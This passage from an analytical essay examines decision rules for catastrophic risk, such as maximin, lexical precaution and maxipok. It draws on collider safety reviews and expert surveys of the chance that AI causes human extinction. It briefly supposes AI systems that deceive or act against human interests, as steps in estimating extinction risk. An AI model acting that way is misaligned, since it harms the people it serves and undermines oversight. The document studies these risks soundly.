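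Even in the final round, where students could win $40, the stakes were tiny compared with a lifetime's income, so the students may have cared less about the worst case than they would in real life. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make losses more vivid by lowering the worst incomes in some practice tables, and by giving some students a $40 credit from which the final round could only subtract. According to *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), which describes the early experiments, lowering the incomes produced no evidence for Rawls's reasoning. Students who were more willing to take risks liked maximin slightly more, the opposite of what one would expect if people chose it out of fear of risk.

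The students' choice of an income floor with the highest average above it does not show that people want the same rule for humanity's survival. In an income distribution, the rich and the poor live at the same time, so a government can tax some people to raise the incomes of others. People in a world where the technology proved safe cannot help those in a world where it killed everyone. Incomes can also change in small steps, and the students could move the floor by $1,000 to see what it cost. Extinction has no such steps, and a policy may reduce its probability without guaranteeing survival. A government could instead set the floor as a maximum acceptable risk, such as a 1% chance of extinction, but such limits have their own difficulties.

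### Small steps towards catastrophe

A stricter way to favour the worst case is to put avoiding catastrophe ahead of every other benefit. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proves two theorems against rules of this kind. In its weakest form, the rule he attacks requires people to reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than another to end in an equally bad catastrophe. It lets them ignore negligible risks and small differences in risk, so that it doesn't forbid everything. Peterson also assumes that some increase in the risk of catastrophe can be exactly offset by a better chance of ordinary benefits. He shows that no consistent ranking of options can satisfy the rule, this assumption and dominance together.

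Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle, objected that without numerical probabilities and values, nobody can identify exactly how much benefit would offset an added risk. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, removed the need for an exact figure by assuming only that large enough benefits can sometimes make up for a slightly higher risk. He argues that most people seem to accept this about AI research, since they support it for the sake of better medical diagnoses and fewer traffic deaths even when they know about the warnings of catastrophe.

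Suppose officials will accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk for a large enough gain in wealth, but will not accept an extra full point for any gain. They must choose among policies numbered 0 to 10, each of which carries 0.1 points more risk than the one before and brings a large enough gain in wealth to be worth it. They therefore prefer each policy to the one before. But policy 10 carries a full point more risk than policy 0, so they also prefer policy 0 to policy 10, and whichever policy they adopt, there is another they prefer.

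The rules of Hurwicz, of Gilboa and Schmeidler, and of Buchak all avoid this circle because each gives every option a single score and selects the option with the highest score. They avoid it only because they let a large enough benefit outweigh the extra risk.

Officials could instead set a limit on total risk and reject any option that exceeds it if another option stays within it. That prevents the circle, but Stefánsson shows that they may then approve every part of a plan and reject the whole, as with the 10,000 laboratory experiments that each passed a threshold. To be consistent, a regulator of farm chemicals would have to make a single decision covering every chemical that anyone will ever submit, even if the chemicals don't interact. An agency that licensed AI systems one at a time would have the same problem.

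### Do the proofs assume too much?

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejects three of Peterson's assumptions, including that people can list the possible outcomes. Many supporters of precaution think it matters most when people can't, as when manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons without suspecting that these gases would destroy ozone. This objection limits what the theorems cover, but it applies less to AI, because people have already named extinction as a possible outcome, even if they haven't thought of every way it could happen.

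Stefánsson's second objection is that Peterson assumes what a defender of strict priority denies. If catastrophes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them, the rule will naturally conflict with a condition that says such benefits can. This is a fair account of where the contradiction comes from, but it leaves the defender unable to accept any trade-off between catastrophes and ordinary benefits. Stefánsson notes that most defenders of the precautionary principle want to allow some.

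In the third objection, a repair team can try method X or method Y to fix a leaking nuclear plant, and might die either way. Suppose, for illustration, that Y kills the team in one state with a probability of 10%, and X kills them in eight states with a probability of 4% each. Y is safer, since its total risk is 10% and X's is 32%. But Peterson's formula compares only the most likely fatal state under each method, 10% against 4%, so it favours X. Stefánsson replies that states in which every option has the same result should be merged, and that the formula is meant for simple cases with one possible catastrophe. A contradiction in the simple cases would still count against any general rule that covers them.

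Peterson replied to the criticisms, and Boyer-Kassem defended them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson would still keep the principle as a guide to what people should believe when the science is uncertain.

Stewart extends both theorems to people who can't compare some probabilities or some values. He asks only which options are acceptable, so two policies can both be acceptable without being equally good. His first theorem applies to a rule that minimises the chance of catastrophe and treats options as equally acceptable when that chance is the same. Suppose two policies each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. The first has an 8% chance of a war that kills half of humanity and a 2% chance of extinction. The second has a 2% chance of the war and an 8% chance of extinction. Both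 policies are acceptable under the rule, but anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the war should accept only the first.

His second theorem assumes only that there is at least one pair of options in which the option with a substantially higher risk of the same kind of catastrophe is still acceptable. This assumption contradicts the strict rule almost by definition, so the proof won't persuade anyone who denies that such a pair exists. But it does show that appealing to deep uncertainty or incomparable values is not enough to defend the rule, and that its defenders must reject every trade-off of this kind.

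### Catastrophe first, everything else second

The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel accept that consequence. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out their proposal. Each option gets two scores:

EV₁ = −(probability of catastrophe)

EV₂ = expected value of the ordinary costs and benefits.

The option with the higher first score wins, and the second score only breaks ties. Such an ordering is called lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The rule satisfies all the usual axioms of expected value except continuity, the condition that any outcome, however bad, is acceptable to risk if its probability is low enough.

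If Licensing is certain to prevent extinction, it ties with Halt on the first score and beats it on the second unless danger is more than 80% likely. If Licensing could fail, Halt ranks higher. Unlike maximin, the rule also ranks a law that halves the risk of extinction above no law, so it would suit Tokson's argument for regulating AI better. If the catastrophe is existential, choosing by the first score amounts to following maxipok.

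Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule mainly by arguing that it accurately describes how people reason about precaution in real cases. They and Steel also argue that, in practice, when probabilities and values are too vague for a full calculation, people may do better by reducing the risk of catastrophe first than by pretending to be precise. Stefánsson grants that this may often be true, but argues that the rule leads to one of three bad results.

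His first example is a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown against a virus. It counts some number of patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, say 5,000. Its experts all predict at most 4,999, so it plans to stay open for the sake of the economy. Then an unreliable expert predicts 5,000. Since he has some chance of being right, no economic gain can justify staying open, even though his prediction is only one patient above the others' maximum. If the government makes the threshold vague to avoid this, it can keep accepting one more patient for more money until it reaches a number that is clearly catastrophic, and then prefer the policy it started with. It could forbid the doubtful steps, but then it may be forbidden to choose either of two neighbouring policies when it has no other options.

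Extinction has a clearer boundary than hospital crowding, and Stefánsson allows that it may differ in kind from any lesser harm. But its probability still poses a problem for the rule. Before physicists at CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN's safety review answered that similar collisions had occurred many times in nature without harm. Rössler was almost certainly wrong, but if his argument deserved any weight, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, however much physicists might learn from it. CERN could ignore risks below a certain probability, but then a tiny change in probability near that threshold would determine the decision, and blurring the threshold would bring back the circle or the deadlock.

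A defender might accept what the rule implies about the collider, but almost any large policy, from a trade agreement to a new airport, might change the probability of extinction by a tiny amount. A government following the rule strictly would have to decide each of these policies on that basis, and would rarely get to weigh the ordinary costs and benefits.

Stewart suggests the reverse order, using a two-stage rule that the philosopher Isaac Levi and others had studied. The chooser first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability in the credible range, and then applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to them. This guards against pointless caution. Suppose someone offers you $25 for certain, $90 if you draw a black ball from Ellsberg's urn, or $90 if you draw a yellow one. Black and yellow balls make up 60 of the 90, so at least one of the two bets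 must be worth $30 or more on average, and the $25 is never the best choice. The two-stage rule therefore discards the $25, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule alone would pick it, because either colour might be missing.

For the three policies, the two-stage rule again picks Licensing if the range of possible probabilities of danger is 5% to 50%, and Open development if the range is 10% to 30%. But the rule needs a range, and Stefánsson doubts that anyone has one for extinction caused by AI, since experts who give figures would readily admit that they are guessing. If no probability can be excluded, all three policies pass the first stage, and the second stage is then the same as maximin, which picks Halt.

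## Whether the probability of extinction can be estimated

Some of the compromise rules become maximin if no probability can be ruled out, so it matters how much people can learn about the chance of something that has never happened. Physicists have faced this problem several times, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues on the American atomic bomb project that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult a senior physicist, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and later said he had never believed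 the idea, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the case that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere in 1946, a year after the first test. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature. Where they lacked data, they assumed the more dangerous value.

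Bethe (1946) made a similar case to the public. He estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about 1 million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in the star, hydrogen takes billions of years to burn, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁷. He called the existing bombs "safe by enormous margins", but wanted a new calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb.

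None of these arguments gave a probability. The figure people remember comes from Compton's interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any calculation had produced such a number. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

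If Compton did use that limit, he accepted a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the 2.3 billion people then alive. The public had no say, and the government kept the 1946 report classified until 1973.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole, or tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate.

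Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded all three disasters and saw no reason for delay. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none had destroyed empty space. The collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so they put the probability of that disaster at no more than

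(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The limits for strangelets were much weaker because they depended on assumptions about how strangelets form and whether they survive. The four physicists used the Moon's continued existence to derive limits ranging from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ for the ten years. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz used the observed rate of exploding stars instead. Their main limit was 2 × 10⁻⁸, and in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* they called the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

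Kent objected that these limits were less reassuring than they looked. In a world of 6 billion people, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 deaths on average, and a risk of 10⁻⁵ means 60,000. Dar and his colleagues had even written that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ each, an average of one would destroy the Earth.

These figures were upper limits, so the true risk could have been far smaller or zero. But the first version of the Brookhaven report had said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the physicists removed the remark, tightened their limits and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent believed that the American government had authorised the collider partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to reauthorise it. He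 argued that to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations were given no weight.

CERN's management commissioned its own review before starting the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 10³¹ complete LHC programmes. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one made in the collider might stay. The reviewers therefore also considered very dense stars, which would have trapped black holes made by cosmic rays. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars, which still exist.

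The review found "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no overall probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the review's authors, mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

At both laboratories, the people who wanted to run the experiment chose its safety reviewers. Kent proposed that society agree on acceptable limits well in advance, with advice from experts who have no stake in the result.

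### When the safety argument may be wrong

A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the argument could contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake may be far larger than the risk it reports. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

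Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total is then

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times what the report says. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so the answer would barely change if the report had said 10⁻⁴⁰.

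One chance in a thousand that a scientific argument is wrong isn't an unduly pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The argument based on exploding stars has about 30 steps, and if each has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, there is about a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong.

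In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in that argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if disasters had destroyed most planets, anyone able to ask about the risk would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and still found a risk of less than 10⁻¹² a year.

If a report that puts the risk at one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk is probably higher, because almost every other possible value is higher. The possibility of such mistakes is not a reason to forbid everything. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but not dropping it might too, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Several independent arguments that a risk is low make the estimate more reliable, because all of them would have to fail.

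The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths and that the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong. The chance of disaster given a mistake would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think nobody had justified a figure that low. Physicists could reply that finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a way for the world to end. Jaffe and colleagues note that the assumptions that weaken the evidence from cosmic rays do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. This is a good reason to choose a very small number, but which number to choose is still a matter of judgement.

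Mistakes of this kind matter much less when the estimated risk is large, because adding one in 100,000 to 10% changes almost nothing. But for AI, nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate the 10%.

### What experts say about AI

Researchers have asked people who study AI for estimates in place of a calculation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They could revise their answers after seeing other people's.

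If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to 12% with practical, affordable precautions. But an outcome could count as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The survey had no question about extinction. Many of the experts had volunteered, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to do so.

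The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much higher threshold for catastrophe. Its standing panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

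The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, had used the same definition of catastrophe. The table compares the median answers.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

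The forecasts behind these medians differ a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in earlier forecasts from the institute's panel came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between the two recent surveys, but probably not all of it. The institute also asked about an AI-caused event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031. The experts in the other survey gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to catastrophe from a single kind of risk, even though their definition required far more deaths. However, that definition also included harms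 that kill nobody.

The best-known question about extinction comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and it set no time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

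*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to the same survey, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Tokson's statement that most experts put the risk at 10% or more is therefore true only at the top of that range. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median dates for two similar milestones, one about automating labour and the other about machines that could do most jobs, were more than 69 years apart.

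Estimates also depend on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and their version of the extinction question asked about "unimpeded" advances. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two AI researchers with high personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving said about 50%, with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

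According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), such figures became widely known in September 2026, after a post by an Anthropic researcher who had resigned. People often call them p(doom), the probability of doom, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term for extinction and others for a wider range of disasters.

AI models' estimates vary much less than people's. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This result adds little evidence about the risk, because the models were trained on what people had written. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

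### Whether such estimates should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. According to Tokson, they hold that extinction caused by AI would be so unlike past events that history cannot be used to estimate its probability. They also think that the state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

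An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, and Bethe could use a well-tested physical theory to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A researcher who answers "5%" in a survey about human extinction has neither kind of evidence. We also can't check such answers against past outcomes, because humans have never gone extinct, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if they did.

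Tokson replies that forecasters can divide the path to extinction into steps that have precedents. They can judge whether AI will surpass people in general ability by looking at the fields in which it already surpasses them. To judge whether such an AI would act against human interests, they can look at systems that have pursued the wrong goal, and at companies and employees that have failed the people they were meant to serve. For the last step, they can look at what happens to species that meet a more capable one. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate for the whole path.

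Suppose one person puts the three steps at 80%, 30% and 20%, each assuming the previous ones have happened. The product is 4.8%. Someone who says 50%, 10% and 5% gets 0.25%. Neither set of estimates is unreasonable, but the first result is about 19 times the second. The calculation also leaves out other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon.

The steps are still useful because they show where people disagree and what evidence might change their minds. There is more evidence about the first step now than when Tokson wrote. The last step has the weakest precedents, because no extinct species had designed its rival or could pass laws about it. Tokson is right that the estimates have some basis, but his method is better at producing a range than a single number.

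Imprecise and disputed probabilities are common in risk management, and regulators can't avoid relying on them when doing nothing is one of the choices. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to draw on, so they relied on their professional judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the unreliability of extinction probability estimates as a reason not to restrict AI, while Tokson takes it as a reason to guard against the worst case. Unreliability alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because each side also needs a view about what a government should do by default and about whether those who want restrictions or those who want to go ahead with AI have to prove their case.

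### Pricing catastrophe as insurers do

Insurers sometimes have to price disasters that have never happened. The American government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the size of the bomb, the wind and the area of contamination. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same regularly for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each.

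In the simplest version of their model, the total loss over a period t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average annual loss is then the average number of catastrophes a year multiplied by the average loss. If AI caused a $100 billion disaster once every 200 years, for example, it would cost an average of $500 million a year.

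Carpenter and colleagues think the main obstacle to estimating the probability is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Writing more scenarios moves some events out of the last group. It might also calm exaggerated fears, since a scenario that sounds alarming in outline may look unlikely once someone spells out every step.

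Insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to assume that the bomb had gone off, so the exercise tested their estimates of the damage and not of the probability. Underwriters would find the probability much harder to estimate for AI. The method also suits cyberattacks and blackouts better than extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive a claim. It may help in estimating the probability of extinction mainly by producing a better list of the ways extinction could happen.

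### When a range is enough

A government may not need a single estimate of the probability of extinction. Sunstein uses "bounded uncertainty" for cases in which people can put limits on a probability but can't say where it lies between them. If the whole range is above or below the break-even probability, comparing expected values leads to the same decision for every probability in the range.

Suppose that Licensing reliably prevents extinction and that extinction scores −950, as in an earlier version of the example. Open development and Licensing then break even when the technology has a 2% chance of being dangerous. These are the expected values at three other probabilities:

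| Probability of danger | Halt | Licensing | Open development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 79.5 | 89.5 |
| 3% | 40 | 78.5 | 68.5 |
| 70% | 40 | 45 | −635 |

If the government knows only that the probability is between 3% and 70%, it can choose Licensing, because Licensing has the highest expected value across the whole range. A range of 1% to 3% is narrower but doesn't settle the choice, because Open development is better by 10 at 1% and Licensing is better by 10 at 3%. The government would then need more evidence or another rule. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule it would choose Licensing, whose lowest expected value in that range is 78.5, compared with 68.5 for Open development.

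The position of the range therefore matters most. To prefer Licensing to Open development, the government needs to be confident only that the danger is above 2%, so people who estimate it at 10% and at 50% have no reason to disagree about that choice. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey disagree about it, since even the middle 90% of their answers fall on both sides of 2%, ranging from 0% to 70%.

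The government in the example needs to know the probability of danger, which is the chance that the technology would cause extinction under Open development. Most surveys measure something slightly different, because people who answer a general question about AI are probably allowing for the laws and safety measures they expect. Someone who expects strict regulation might therefore say 1% and still think that unregulated development would be very dangerous. Survey questions are more useful for choosing a policy if they specify one, as Saeri and colleagues' questions did in outline.

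A range of probabilities may rule out one policy without showing which of the others is best. If Licensing's safety conditions would fail in one dangerous case out of ten, Halt is the best policy when the probability of danger is above about 27%. With a range of 3% to 70%, the government could then reject Open development but could not choose between Licensing and Halt.

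## When every option could end in catastrophe

In the examples so far, Halt has always guaranteed that humanity survives. No real policy can guarantee that, which is a problem for maximin. A government that stops one technology still faces wars, pandemics and asteroids.

### Bostrom's objection and maxipok

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) illustrates the problem with a disaster that nobody could prevent. Some people feared that particle colliders could cause empty space to collapse. Such a collapse might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and be about to reach the Earth. The worst case of every action is therefore imminent extinction, so maximin favours whichever action would be best in that case. This implies that everyone should start "partying as if there were no tomorrow", which Bostrom finds implausible.

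This happens if we add to the original table a doomed state, in which everyone dies next week under any policy, and a fourth policy, Party, which spends the country's savings on celebrations. Party scores 1 in the doomed state, where the other policies score 0, and 5 in the safe and dangerous states. Maximin picks Party because its worst score is 1, while the other policies can score 0. Minimax regret still picks Licensing, which falls only 1 short of the best result in the doomed state, while Party falls 95 short if the technology is safe. Expected value hardly changes either, since the doomed state is very improbable and the policies barely differ in it.

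Bostrom proposes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole follow maxipok instead, which means making an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible, because such a catastrophe would destroy so much. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

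Bostrom calculates that if Earth can support a billion people at any time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much, in expectation, as saving 100 million lives. Critics could call this reasoning fanatical because it multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, but Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb and accepts that people have other moral aims.

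Maxipok can still rank policies that might all end in extinction, but somebody has to estimate the probabilities.

### A disaster that only the technology could prevent

The doomed state is easy to dismiss because no policy affects it. A disaster that the technology could avert is harder to dismiss. For example, an engineered pandemic that people could stop only with advanced AI would kill everyone under Halt.

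| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Payoff if the disaster strikes | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Licensing | 80 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Open development | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 40 |

Maximin now picks Licensing, the only policy that avoids extinction in all three states, and would do so however improbable the disaster was. Maximin does not always favour stopping a dangerous technology, because stopping it can also lead to extinction.

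Suppose the safety conditions do not work, so that Licensing also scores 0 in the dangerous state. Every policy then has a lowest payoff of 0, and maximin ranks them all equally. Halt still loses under minimax regret because its largest regret is 90, compared with 40 for each of the others. Scoring extinction at −L does not help Halt, because all three regrets rise by L. When Halt was the only policy that excluded extinction, a large enough L made it the choice under minimax regret, but adding one more state to the list removes that advantage.

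A defender of maximin could break the tie with leximin, which compares the lowest payoffs and, if they are equal, the second-lowest, and so on. Here it picks Open development, whose second-lowest payoff is 90. Open development should rank above Licensing, since safety conditions that never work only slow people down. But leximin's choice also depends on how finely someone divides the states. The next table shows each policy's payoffs from lowest to highest under three lists of states.

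| States on the list | Halt | Licensing | Open development | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, dangerous, disaster | 0, 40, 40 | 0, 70, 80 | 0, 90, 100 | Open development |
| The same, but the safety conditions work in one dangerous state and fail in another | 0, 40, 40, 40 | 0, 30, 70, 80 | 0, 0, 90, 100 | Halt |
| The same again, with two kinds of disaster | 0, 0, 40, 40, 40 | 0, 30, 70, 70, 80 | 0, 0, 90, 90, 100 | Licensing |

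The second list at least describes a different situation, in which licensing sometimes helps. The third only gives separate names to two disasters with the same payoffs, yet this changes leximin's recommendation from Halt to Licensing. A government could hardly defend choosing a policy for that reason.

Maxipok handles the second and third lists in the same way. If the danger has a 10% probability and the safety conditions fail in one dangerous case out of ten, Licensing carries a 1% risk of extinction and Open development 10%. Halt carries whatever risk the disaster poses, so maxipok favours Halt if that risk is below 1% and Licensing if it is above. Bostrom thinks natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are extremely unlikely to end humanity in any one century, because it has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. A disaster likely enough to make maxipok favour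 Licensing over Halt would therefore probably have to be caused by people.

### Which disasters belong on the list

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic would rule out the collapse of empty space, and with it the advice to party. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and accepted that people have to leave out far-fetched scenarios. But in *The Limits of Precaution* (1997), he found it difficult to decide in a principled way which scenarios are too far-fetched.

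In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) later suggested two tests for arguments that reject or support a technology merely because it could lead to some result. Such arguments are sometimes sound. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, it is reasonable to tell him not to pull the trigger, even though nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded. But people can invent such arguments without limit, since almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war.

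Hansson's test of alternative causes is to check whether an outcome would be just as plausible without the technology. The collapse of empty space would be, so its possibility gives no reason to choose one policy over another. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Some enthusiasts argued for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, because it might make cheap drinking water from seawater. Hansson replies that another technology might do so first, and that enthusiasts need to give at least a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it. Likewise, someone who says that only advanced AI could stop a future pandemic has to explain why better vaccines and quarantines would not.

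To apply his test of alternative effects, we check whether an opposite result is at least as plausible. Insect-sized robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. AI might help someone design a lethal virus or help doctors stop one. If neither possibility is more plausible than the other, we can't use either to decide whether to develop AI. People who think one is more plausible can argue for it, but they are then comparing likelihoods, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

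In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) describe a dilemma about how much evidence of harm the principle should require. If any hint of harm counts as a threat, every risky activity calls for precautions, but if only well-supported harms count, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

So a test of realism protects maximin from Bostrom's example but not from the disaster in the table. Maximin selects Halt if officials decide that the disaster is too far-fetched to list, and Licensing if they decide that it is just credible enough. The policy therefore depends on a yes-or-no judgment, even though evidence comes in degrees.

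### Whether precaution forbids everything

Hansson also concluded in 1997 that people have to apply precaution symmetrically, because a ban can do harm just as the activity it stops can. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) uses this point to object to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which demand regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal, which is also dangerous, so the principle forbids both closing the nuclear plants and keeping them.

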